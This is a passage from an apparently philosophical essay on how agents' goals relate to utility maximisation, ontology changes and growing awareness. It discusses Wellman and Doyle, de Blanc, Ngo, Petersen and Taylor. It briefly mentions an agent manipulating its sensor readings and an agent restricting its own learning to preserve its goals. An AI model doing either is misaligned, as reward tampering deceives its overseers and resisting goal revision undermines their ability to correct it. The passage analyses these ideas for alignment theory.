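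If we subtract 0.004 from the agent's utility for each extra batch, it will make two more and then stop, because a third would add only 0.0025. The agent's behaviour also depends on when U requires the alloy to exist. If any time will do, nothing that happens after the agent has made the alloy can lower the agent's utility. If the alloy must exist in 2050, the agent has a reason to store samples and guard them.

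### Goals with other things equal

Subtracting a cost gives the function more than two values. The computer scientists Michael Wellman and Jon Doyle argued that this is normal. In the planning programs of their time, a goal was a condition that each possible state either satisfied or didn't. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (1991), they asked what such a goal implies about an agent's preferences.

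They gave several reasons to reject the obvious answer, the two-valued function U. Adopting a goal usually involves some commitment to pursuing it, while a utility function expresses only how desirable the outcomes are. Even when they set commitment aside, they found that a two-valued function covers only one goal, doesn't show how to combine several, and leaves out everything else the agent cares about.

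Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas can differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good they are, whether it slipped on a peel, and whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. The monkey may prefer many outcomes without bananas to many with them. If we judge the monkey only by the two-valued function, we will find nothing irrational in a plan that gets one rotten banana after a week of effort.

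A two-valued function can still rank plans when success is uncertain, as it did for the laboratory. Wellman and Doyle mention chess, where a program can value each position by its probability of winning from there. But they add that even a chess player may care about draws, or may care more about one game in a match than another. The laboratory's U also leaves out everything except success, so it ranks a plan with a 0.51 chance of success that bankrupts the laboratory above a plan with a 0.50 chance that costs almost nothing.

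Their alternative is that a goal is something the agent prefers to its opposite when other things are equal. To make this precise, they describe each outcome by several attributes. One attribute records whether the goal γ is met, and β stands for all the others. Then γ is a goal if

(γ, β) is at least as good as (not γ, β)

for every value of β where both outcomes are possible. It is a strict goal if, in addition, at least one of these preferences is strict. So if the laboratory has the alloy as a goal, it never prefers a cheap failure to a success that is just as cheap, or a failure that injures someone to a success that causes the same injury. The definition leaves open whether it prefers a success that injures someone to a failure that doesn't.

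Achieving a goal doesn't always raise expected utility, because the ways of achieving it may make other things worse. A planner also can't always split a goal into parts. A laboratory might want a new furnace together with someone trained to run it, but not the furnace alone, because an untrained operator could start a fire.

Whether something counts as a goal can depend on how we describe the outcomes. Wellman and Doyle give an example with three facts: whether I am wearing a raincoat, whether I am out in the rain, and whether my dog has fleas. I prefer to wear the raincoat if I am out in the rain and not to wear it otherwise. If we describe outcomes by these three facts, wearing a raincoat is not a goal, because I sometimes prefer not to wear one.

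But suppose we replace "I am out in the rain" with two attributes: "I am wearing a raincoat and not out in the rain" and "I am not wearing a raincoat and not out in the rain". When I am not out in the rain, taking off the raincoat changes both of these, so other things are no longer equal. The only comparisons left are those in the rain, where I prefer the raincoat. Wearing a raincoat has become a goal, although my preferences haven't changed.

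They prove that this can happen whenever neither a condition nor its opposite is a strict goal under some description. Unless the agent is indifferent to the condition under every description, the condition will be a strict goal under one description and its opposite will be a strict goal under another. One way to avoid this is to look for a more basic goal, such as staying dry.

This supports part of Villarreal's view, namely that what we call an agent's goal can depend on the other concepts we use to describe its situation. Here the dependence follows from ordinary decision theory. But the agent in the example has a complete ranking of outcomes throughout, which a utility function can represent, so a goal can depend on other concepts even when the agent is a maximiser.

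### Two goals that conflict

Suppose the laboratory has a second goal, to keep the river beside it clean. The plan that tries new mixtures produces more waste:

| | Chance of a suitable alloy | Chance of a clean river |
|---|---|---|
| Vary known recipes | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Try new mixtures | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Even a careful description of the alloy and the river won't determine which plan is better. Likewise, from a set of goals as Wellman and Doyle define them, we can infer only that one outcome is at least as good as another if it meets every goal the other meets and is the same in all other respects. The goals alone don't rank a world with the alloy and a dirty river against a world with a clean river and no alloy.

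This is not quite a preferential gap in Thornley's sense, because Wellman and Doyle assume that the agent has a complete ranking and that its goals reveal only part of it. To find the rest, we need to know how strongly the agent cares about each goal and whether meeting one changes the value of meeting the other. In the simplest case, the alloy adds a to the utility of a world and a clean river adds r, whatever else happens. Trying new mixtures is then worth 0.5a + 0.6r, and varying known recipes is worth 0.3a + 0.9r, so trying new mixtures is better if a is more than 1.5 times r.

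The dominated-strategy argument applies here, as it did to Robert's hospital budget. Suppose the director cares only about the chance of the alloy and the chance of a clean river, and each is 50 per cent. In January, the director accepts a change that raises the alloy's chance by 2 percentage points and lowers the river's by 3. In June, the director accepts another that raises the river's chance by 2 points and lowers the alloy's by 3. Both chances are now 49 per cent, so the director would have done better to refuse both changes.

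A director who always trades the two goals at the same rate will never make this mistake. A director with no fixed rate will also avoid it by following Thornley's policy and refusing the June change, because that change leads to something worse than what the director turned down in January.

So the argument gives the director a reason to coordinate decisions about the alloy and the river, but it doesn't settle how much the river matters or require a less abstract description of the alloy. The director could lose out in the same way when trading apples against pears, and the remedy would be the same.

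### Goals as functions of functions

An agent can use information about its options to make a choice in ways other than maximising. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2014) gives a more general description of goals, with maximising as a special case.

They start with a set X of moves the agent can make and a set R of possible outcomes. A context is a function p from X to R, which gives the outcome of each move. An agent's goal is then a rule that takes the whole context and returns the outcomes the agent considers good. They call such a rule a quantifier. A similar rule, called a selection function, returns the good moves instead:

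- quantifier: (X → R) → sets of outcomes
- selection function: (X → R) → sets of moves

Suppose the laboratory adds a third plan with a 0.4 chance of success. Its moves are the three plans, and we can treat their chances of success as the outcomes. A maximiser's quantifier returns the highest value, 0.5, and its selection function returns the plan that achieves it. But other rules are possible in the same context:

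| Rule | Plans it selects (chances 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4) |
|---|---|
| Highest chance | The second |
| Any chance of at least 0.35 | The second and the third |
| Second-highest chance | The third |

The middle rule is what Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough. An agent that uses it can stop when it finds a plan above the threshold. Wellman and Doyle see this as one advantage of goals, because an agent can check whether it has met a goal without searching for something better. The last rule looks odd for a laboratory, but Hedges and colleagues give the example of a restaurant guest who always orders the second most expensive wine.

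The framework also allows incomplete preferences. If an agent prefers A to B and can't rank C against either, its selection function returns both A and C, because neither is worse than anything available.

A goal can depend on how an outcome comes about. Suppose three judges choose between two contestants, A and B, by majority vote, and the third judge wants only to have voted for the winner. If the other two both vote for A, the third judge prefers to vote for A as well. No ranking of the contestants could explain this preference, because A wins either way. If p(x) is the winner when the third judge votes for x, the judge is looking for a vote x such that p(x) = x, which mathematicians call a fixed point.

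We can still give this judge a utility function if we add the judge's own vote to the outcome and assign 1 when the vote matches the winner. Hedges and colleagues prove a similar result for any game in which every player's selection function always returns at least one move. We can replace each selection function with a utility of 1 if the player's move is among those the function returns, given the other players' moves, and 0 otherwise. The new game has the same stable outcomes as the original, meaning those in which no player has a reason to change their move.

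So utility functions can fit any behaviour that Hedges and colleagues' framework describes. The construction resembles Shah's function for the twitching robot, which rewards the agent for doing what it does anyway. Hedges and colleagues argue that their version lets an analyst change one player's goal without redefining the outcomes for everyone, and describe the wine drinker's habit without pretending that it comes from a calculation of utilities. These are good reasons for a modeller to use it, but they don't count against the dominated-strategy argument.

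The word "higher-order" in their title could also mislead a reader of Villarreal. A higher-order function is one that takes another function as its input. Finding a maximum is an example, since it takes a function such as p and returns its greatest value. An agent that maximises a count of paperclips therefore has a higher-order goal in this sense, but a first-order goal in Villarreal's. The framework neither supports nor refutes his claim that maximisers can't have higher-order signs as goals.

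The description of the alloy is close to maximising. Hedges and colleagues took the name "quantifier" from logic, where "there is an x such that" also takes a function as its input. Here, the function gives each thing the value 1 (true) if it fits the description and 0 (false) if it doesn't. At least one thing fits the description exactly when the maximum of this function is 1, so checking whether a world contains a suitable alloy is a small maximisation.

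The framework is less helpful with new things, because the sets X and R must be defined before the agent can have a goal. A research plan that nobody has thought of isn't in X. The framework also makes it easy to state a goal that no available move can meet. Hedges and colleagues describe an agent that considers only a million dollars a good outcome when none of its moves leads to that outcome. Similarly, if a laboratory wants a suitable alloy and none of its plans is certain to produce one, "choose a plan that produces the alloy" doesn't help it choose. The laboratory then needs another rule, such as choosing the plan with the best chance of success.

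### Goal-models

Richard Ngo doubts that a utility function is the right way to think about ambitious goals. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), he suggests that an intelligent agent has a model of how it wants the world to be, of the same kind as its model of how the world is. This makes it possible to talk about the distance between the world and the goal. He took the idea from predictive processing, a theory in which beliefs and goals are both models that predict what the agent will observe and do. He calls his proposal "fairly inchoate", partly because he isn't sure what a world-model is.

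In his view, utility functions are "global but shallow" and goal-models are "local but deep". A utility function must assign a number to every possible state of the world, so the usual examples depend on simple features, such as the goods people consume or how well off they are. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together, but they might find it very hard to score a cathedral that falls short of the ideal, or to choose between a chance of one such cathedral and a chance of another.

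This is a fair description of many utility functions, but the theory doesn't require them to be shallow. A function could give 1 to worlds with a cathedral that matches the architect's detailed ideal and 0 to the rest. A commenter on the post compares the difference to the one between a program, which shows how to get from an input to an answer, and a table of its results, which lists only the answers. The commenter adds that a preference ordering can sometimes be derived from a goal-model, at least for situations where the agent has to act. On this view, an agent could have a goal-model and still make choices that fit a utility function.

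The architect also knows much more about the goal than the physicist does. A goal-model of a cathedral can include the vaults and the windows, but nobody can yet model how the parts of a theory of quantum gravity fit together. Ngo says his picture works best when the agent is already close to its goal. He compares such an agent to a rocket that keeps checking and correcting its course without working out how bad it would be to miss in each direction. A high-school student who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer this way, and first has to choose between plans by their chances of success. The laboratory was in the student's position when it chose between plans with chances of 0.3 and 0.5.

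Ngo then asks where the standards for such choices come from. He suggests that people choose the goals and plans that best fit their picture of themselves, such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful", and that keeping this picture intact is another kind of steering. That may well be how people choose their goals. But someone who wants to be both good and successful will still sometimes have to give up some of one to get more of the other, which is the same problem the director faced with the alloy and the river.

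Another commenter describes a simple program that acts from a model of its goal. It learns to predict what players do in video games. To choose an action, it predicts what a player who goes on to win would do next, and does that. It has no utility function and may be unable to estimate its chance of winning. The commenter reports that such programs play quite well but don't reliably choose the action most likely to win.

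To see why, suppose 90 earlier laboratories varied known recipes and 27 succeeded, while 10 tried new mixtures and 5 succeeded. The chances of success are 0.3 and 0.5, as before. But of the 32 laboratories that succeeded, 27 had varied known recipes, so a program that chooses by predicting what a successful laboratory would have done will vary known recipes about 84 per cent of the time. Ngo doesn't commit himself to this way of choosing. An agent with a goal-model could instead compare how often each plan has worked, and it would then choose the new mixtures, as the maximiser did.

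## When an agent's concepts and known possibilities change

Researchers looking for a light, strong alloy can use the same concepts of density and strength throughout their search. Physicists looking for a theory of quantum gravity may not be able to keep their concepts, because the right theory might replace the concepts of space and time they used to describe what they wanted. Villarreal's objection is strongest in cases like this. In *galatea and the windup toy*, he writes that an agent that lets its model of the world develop necessarily lets its goal change too.

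The dominated-strategy argument compares strategies by ranking their possible outcomes, and it assumes that the set of outcomes and the ranking stay the same from the agent's first choice to its last. An agent that seeks something new may change both. It may find that its best theory no longer includes anything its goal refers to, or it may discover an outcome it had never thought of, and so never ranked. If it then pays to reverse an earlier choice, it isn't obvious whether we should use the old ranking or the new one to judge whether it has lost anything.

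### Carrying a goal from one model to another

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied what happens when an agent replaces its ontology, meaning its model of what the world contains. His first example is an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer work out the utility of any state.

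One could avoid the problem by defining the utility function over the agent's sensor readings, since the agent receives the same kinds of readings whatever it believes. De Blanc rejects this because the agent might manipulate the readings, like the laboratory that rigs its testing machine.

His own method applies to simple models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the model from one state to another with some probability, and each state produces a sensor reading with some probability. To find the utility of a state in the new model, the agent translates it into the old model and looks up its utility there. A new state may resemble several old ones, so the translation φ gives a probability to each old state, and the agent takes the average:

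U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o), summed over the old states o.

To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back, we should get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc scores each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A program then adjusts both translations to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

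De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program produced the translation in the second column below. He considers only the goal of standing at the right end, but we can apply the same translation to an agent that wanted to stand in the third location.

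| New location | Old location it translates to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the first goal, the agent goes to the new right end, as most people would expect. With the second, it goes to the fourth location, which is next to the right end, as the old third location was. But the old third location was also two steps from the left end, and the new third location still is. The agent's old goal doesn't determine whether distance from the left end or the right end matters. Even the first goal is slightly unclear, because the old right end was three steps from the left end, and the location at that distance is now one step short of the right end. De Blanc allows that, "stretching plausibility a bit",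 the agent might stand there.

The method involves other choices too. The program produced different translations in different runs, and de Blanc reports the best of ten. He adds up errors about movement and errors about sensor readings with equal weight, and other weights might favour another translation. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

A more serious limitation, for an agent that seeks something new, is that an average of old utilities can't be higher than the highest of them. The method can carry a goal into a new model, but it can't give anything there a higher utility than the best thing in the old one. If the agent finds a door from the corridor into a garden, the method has to treat the garden as some mixture of corridor locations, so the garden can never get a higher utility than the right end.

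*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests starting instead from a specification, which the agent matches to objects in whatever model it learns. This resembles the function built from a description of the alloy. In the corridor, "the place where moving right makes no difference" describes the right end in both models, so no translation is needed. But "next to the right end" and "two steps from the left end" describe different places in the new corridor, so someone who wanted the third location has to choose between them.

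### Goals that refer to the agent's own model

An agent's model usually contains latent variables, which the agent can't observe directly. For example, we have to infer another person's happiness from what they say and do. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that human values depend on variables like these in people's own models of the world. An AI that wanted to learn someone's values might show them pictures of two possible worlds and ask which is better. If a genocide is taking place in one of them, in a country that hardly appears in the pictures, they may rank the two worlds about equally, although they would prefer the one without the genocide. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* points out that an AI relying only on such answers would aim for worlds that people judge to be good, even if those worlds contained suffering they couldn't see.

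The AI therefore has to work out what the person's variables refer to, and its own model may contain nothing that corresponds to them. This supports Villarreal's view that we can't separate a goal from the concepts an agent uses to represent it. But the example also counts against him, because someone who learns about the genocide will change their answer and say that their first answer was a mistake. It could only have been a mistake if they already cared about the people in that country. So new knowledge can change how someone ranks two worlds without changing what they value.

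In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) argues that nobody could program even a slightly abstract goal in full. (He is not the Petersen who proved the results about preferential gaps.) His example is the goal of maximising paperclips. Programmers would have to decide whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, simulated paperclips, and ordinary paperclips that nobody will ever use because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more paperclips. They could settle some of these questions in advance, but there would always be others. They could also show the machine a sample and ask for more things like it, but they would then have to specify what counts as like it.

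The agent would have to learn the missing details itself, which leads to a dilemma that Petersen names after David Hume. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that an agent can fill in a vague goal by making its goals and beliefs coherent. For instance, it can't coherently both require and forbid paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres, or aim to make them from a material it believes doesn't exist. He says this standard of coherence is too formal to count as a goal.

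Petersen thinks that an agent filling in its goal in this way would have to consider what its makers wanted, and eventually what everyone wants, which would make it ethical. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically turn out like this at about 30 per cent. He acknowledges that an agent can be coherent without being ethical, citing the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If the programmers specified a paperclip's alloy, shape and size precisely enough, the agent might have nothing left to learn about its goal.

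An agent with an unfinished goal can still be a maximiser. Petersen describes a proposal that Nick Bostrom took from Daniel Dewey, in which the agent gives each possible utility function a probability of being the right one and maximises their probability-weighted average. Suppose one plan makes 100 paperclips, and another makes 60 paperclips and 60 staples. If the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that staples count, the second plan is worth 60 + 0.5 × 60 = 90, so the agent chooses the first. It would choose the second if the chance were above two thirds. But to learn whether staples count, the agent needs some criterion for the right utility function, and Petersen says it is a mystery how we could specify one in detail.

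### Possibilities the agent has not thought of

The paperclip agent at least knows that staples exist. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson consider agents with limited awareness, who haven't thought of some possibilities that matter to their decisions. Their example is a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to control the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She asks whether the moth will eat the cactus, but it doesn't occur to her that the moth might eat native plants instead and become a pest itself. In the 1920s, Australians released a moth that eradicated the cactus, but some similar introductions ended badly.

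In a theory like Savage's, where the states and outcomes are fixed in advance, an agent learns by conditionalisation. When it finds out that something is true, it rules out whatever conflicts with this and scales up the remaining probabilities in proportion. An agent can't do this with a possibility it has never assigned a probability to.

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, which they called reverse Bayesianism. The agent gives the new possibility some probability and scales down the old ones in proportion. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states the rule as

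π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

for any two events E and F that the agent already knew about, where π₀ is its probability before the discovery and π₁ its probability afterwards. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that a bacterium causes a disease and a 25 per cent chance that a virus does. The researcher then hears for the first time that a misfolded protein can be infectious, and gives this explanation a probability of 20 per cent. The other two fall to 60 and 20 per cent, so the bacterium is still three times as likely as the virus. If an experiment later rules out the protein, conditionalising brings back the original 75 and 25.

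The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new explanation should get. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, call this a key feature of the model and add an assumption that narrows the choice. The rule may also be wrong. If the conservationist realises that the moth could live on native plants, she has a reason to think it less likely to eat the cactus, so the odds between her two original possibilities should change. Stefánsson, summarising joint work with Steele, says that the rule is not appropriate in general and that they defend a more restricted one. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, discusses counterexamples by Anna Mahtani and proposes that the agent first revises which possibilities it recognises and then, in a separate step, extends its beliefs to them.

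So far this concerns only probabilities. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) identifies a key axiom behind reverse Bayesianism, that becoming aware of more does not change an agent's risk preferences. Suppose the holidaymaker, who valued Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 0.75 and Cardiff at 1, hears of Lisbon for the first time and finds Cardiff exactly as good as an even chance of Lisbon or Amsterdam. Lisbon then has a utility of 2, and the other three keep the utilities they had. Unlike in de Blanc's method, a new outcome can be better than all the old ones. But the holidaymaker's earlier preferences didn't imply that Lisbon would be worth 2 rather than 0.5, so Villarreal is right that this new judgement adds something to them.

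Villarreal also asked what value a maximiser should give to states it has never thought of. Steele and Stefánsson observe that we can often predict that we will become aware of something new, even though we can't predict what it will be. They report Evan Piermont's test for whether someone expects this. Suppose someone can choose now among all the plans they can conceive of, including conditional ones such as "if the trial fails, try the second drug". If they expect to think of nothing new, they gain nothing by waiting, because a plan can already cover every case. So if they will pay to postpone the choice, they must expect to think of something new.

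In a 2017 paper, Karni and Vierø showed that an agent with such expectations can still maximise expected utility if its preferences are consistent in certain ways. We can infer from its choices how good or bad it expects the unknown outcome to be. A maximiser can therefore have a utility for "something I haven't thought of", which answers Villarreal's question in principle, though it may be very hard to choose a sensible number. *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2022) discusses the philosopher Laurie Paul's argument that the principles of rational choice give no guidance on many life-changing decisions, because people expect one of the options to transform them.

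### Selling a compound and buying it back

Suppose a laboratory has an old compound that it uses only to train new staff. That use is worth $600 to the laboratory, so it sells the compound for $1,000. A month later, a researcher thinks of a mechanism behind a disease that nobody had thought of before, and realises that the compound might block it. The compound is now worth $5,000 to the laboratory, which buys it back for $3,000. The laboratory ends up with the same compound and $2,000 less, just as the agent with circular preferences ended up with the same slice of pizza and three fewer pennies.

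We can compare the laboratory's strategies by adding the money it gains to the value of the compound, if it has the compound at the end:

| | No new use appears | A new use appears |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the compound | $600 | $5,000 |
| Sell it, and buy it back if a use appears | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Sell it, and never buy it back | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Once the new use has appeared, the laboratory is right to buy the compound back, because it ends up with $3,000 rather than $1,000. Selling the compound and buying it back if a new use appears isn't dominated by keeping it, because selling leaves the laboratory $400 better off if no use appears.

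When the laboratory sold the compound, it had considered only the case in the first column, where selling was better. Its strategy isn't dominated even if we judge it by every case, including those the laboratory couldn't conceive of, because the first column still counts. We could call the strategy dominated only by ignoring every case except the one that happened, and by that standard a walker who leaves an umbrella at home and gets wet has also followed a dominated strategy.

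This result doesn't depend on whether the laboratory's goal has changed. Villarreal could say that the laboratory has a new goal because its idea of a cure has changed. Someone else could say that it wanted a cure all along and has learned how to find one. On either view, the laboratory would always rather have the compound and $2,000 than the compound alone, but it couldn't have known when it made the sale that doing so would cost it that money.

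If the laboratory had known the discovery was coming, only the second column would matter. Keeping the compound would give it $5,000, while selling it and buying it back would give it $3,000. The strategy would then be dominated, even though the laboratory's concepts were about to change.

More often, an agent will know only that a discovery is possible. Suppose one in five of the compounds the laboratory has sold later turned out to have a valuable use. The laboratory can't say what use this compound might have, but it can estimate a 20 per cent chance that it has one. Keeping the compound is then worth 0.8 × $600 + 0.2 × $5,000 = $1,480, and selling it is worth 0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $3,000 = $1,400, so the laboratory should keep it. Selling would be better if the chance were below one sixth.

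The laboratory could do better still by selling the compound for $1,000 and paying the buyer $100 for the right to buy it back at the same price. It would end up with $900 if no use appears and $4,900 if one does, an average of $1,700. Like the person in Piermont's test, it would pay to keep a choice open because it expects to think of something new.

A laboratory that ignored its record and went on valuing every compound at its present use would lose money on average, and a dealer who knew the record could profit at its expense. It would also violate Reflection, a general principle in decision theory that an agent's present probability for something should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the principle with the conservationist. If she thinks a forecast is equally likely to leave her 60 or 90 per cent sure that the moth will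 eat the cactus, she should be 75 per cent sure now. They defend a version of Reflection for growing awareness with a Dutch book argument, the kind of argument that began the debate about dominated strategies.

An agent can also foresee a change in its preferences that isn't caused by a discovery. Petersen retells the philosopher Sharon Street's story of Hortense, who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday but minds it like anyone else once Tuesday comes. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel it when the day arrives, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there, and Street points out that paying for the anaesthetic would be simpler.

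If Villarreal is right that an agent's goal changes as it learns, an agent that knows its goal will change is in Hortense's position and has a reason to restrict its own learning, or at least to prepare for a successor with other aims. But an agent that expects only to understand its goal better has a reason to learn as much as it can. The implications of the dominated-strategy argument therefore depend on whether learning changes an agent's goal or only improves the agent's understanding of it.

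### Do goals vary with intelligence?

Villarreal has said that he generally agrees with Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) on how intelligence affects goals. Taylor starts from Yudkowsky's strong version of the orthogonality thesis, according to which creating an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of computing how to achieve the goal. She takes this to imply that the length of the agent's program is roughly the length needed for its intelligence plus the length needed to specify its goal. She rejects both this thesis and the opposite extreme, that all agents approach the same goal as they become more intelligent. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but different agents needn't end up with the same ones.

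One of her arguments relies on money pumps. Maximising expected utility in a complicated world takes more computation than simple agents can do, so they will usually have inconsistent values. More intelligent agents will tend to become consistent, because inconsistency leads to losses, so values and intelligence are related. If this is right, the dominated-strategy argument supports a conclusion close to Villarreal's. But it only relates intelligence to how consistent an agent's values are, not to what the agent values. Grace's agent, for example, settled on a rate of about twelve blue balls for a red one, but still wanted the balls it had wanted before.

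Taylor also argues that we can't always separate an agent's values from its beliefs. Take the walker who thought rain 60 per cent likely. Suppose we double the weight of rain relative to no rain, which makes rain 75 per cent likely, and halve the utility of everything that happens in the rain:

| | Rain (probability 0.75) | No rain (probability 0.25) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 2.5 | 5 | 3.125 |
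| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |

The original expected utilities were 5 and 4. Both have shrunk by the same factor, so a walker with the new numbers will make the same choice as one with the original numbers, whatever weather forecast they both hear. This requires treating being dry under an umbrella in the rain as a different outcome from being dry with an umbrella on a fine day. Taylor concludes that if beliefs change with intelligence, values probably do too. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, because some parts of an agent's beliefs might change while others stay fixed. Villarreal needs to show from an agent's choices that its goal has changed, and the example also makes that hard to do.

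Taylor's argument from changing ontologies is closer to his. More intelligent agents tend to have more realistic models of the world, and we usually define a utility function in terms of some model, so an agent's utility function will tend to vary with its intelligence. Taylor finds de Blanc's solution to this unsatisfying. An old goal carries over easily when a new model only adds detail to the old one, but relativity also contradicts Newton's physics. In the comments, she compares this to finding that a house has more rooms than you thought and that they connect in different ways, so that your old plan fits only if you distort it. De Blanc measures the distortion and keeps it as small as possible, but she thinks that choosing the measure is more like having a preference than following a rule of rationality.

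The third location in the corridor supports Taylor on this point, because an agent can't discover by studying the corridor whether it should care more about the distance to one end or to the other. A commenter answered that the lack of a solution so far is very weak evidence that none exists, and suggested that someone might find a general procedure for carrying values from any ontology to any other. Another commenter thought that a weaker form of orthogonality survives, in which an agent of any intelligence could in principle come to have any utility function that is coherent and whose ontology closely matches reality. Taylor mainly argues against the strong form, and regards the weak one only as doubtful.

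Many of the changes she describes don't require a new goal. Suppose a laboratory director wants to keep the river clean, and judges it by its colour and smell. A chemist then discovers that an invisible, odourless solvent from the laboratory is killing the fish. The director starts testing the water and pays to remove the solvent. If the director says "I thought the river was clean, but I was wrong", the goal hasn't changed and the director has become better at applying it. The director would presumably have paid for the test earlier if anyone had offered it, just as the laboratory tested its furnace to improve its chance of making the alloy. Someone who cared only about the river's colour and smell would have had no reason to pay.

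This reply answers most of what Villarreal says about knowledge and goals. It also helps address Taylor's observation that animals that can't do mathematics don't value mathematical beauty. A commenter pointed out that this observation is about an agent's ability to understand a goal, not its ability to achieve one. An agent may need a certain level of intelligence to have a particular goal, but still keep that goal as it becomes more intelligent.

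The reply doesn't work when the old goal leaves the new case open. An agent told to make paperclips can study materials science for years without finding out whether a paperclip 20 nanometres long counts, unless it also has some standard for interpreting its instructions. If two such agents answer differently, neither is mistaken about what it wanted. A more intelligent agent can make and imagine more things, so it will meet more of these cases, and its goal will come to include decisions about them that a less intelligent agent never had to make.

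On a scale from 0 degrees, where values converge completely, to 90 degrees, where they are independent of intelligence, Taylor's very rough guess is about 3 degrees, although she says it is unclear what question she is answering. A commenter suspected 60. An agent that counts tiny paperclips and one that doesn't maximise different things, but each could have made its decision without following a dominated strategy.
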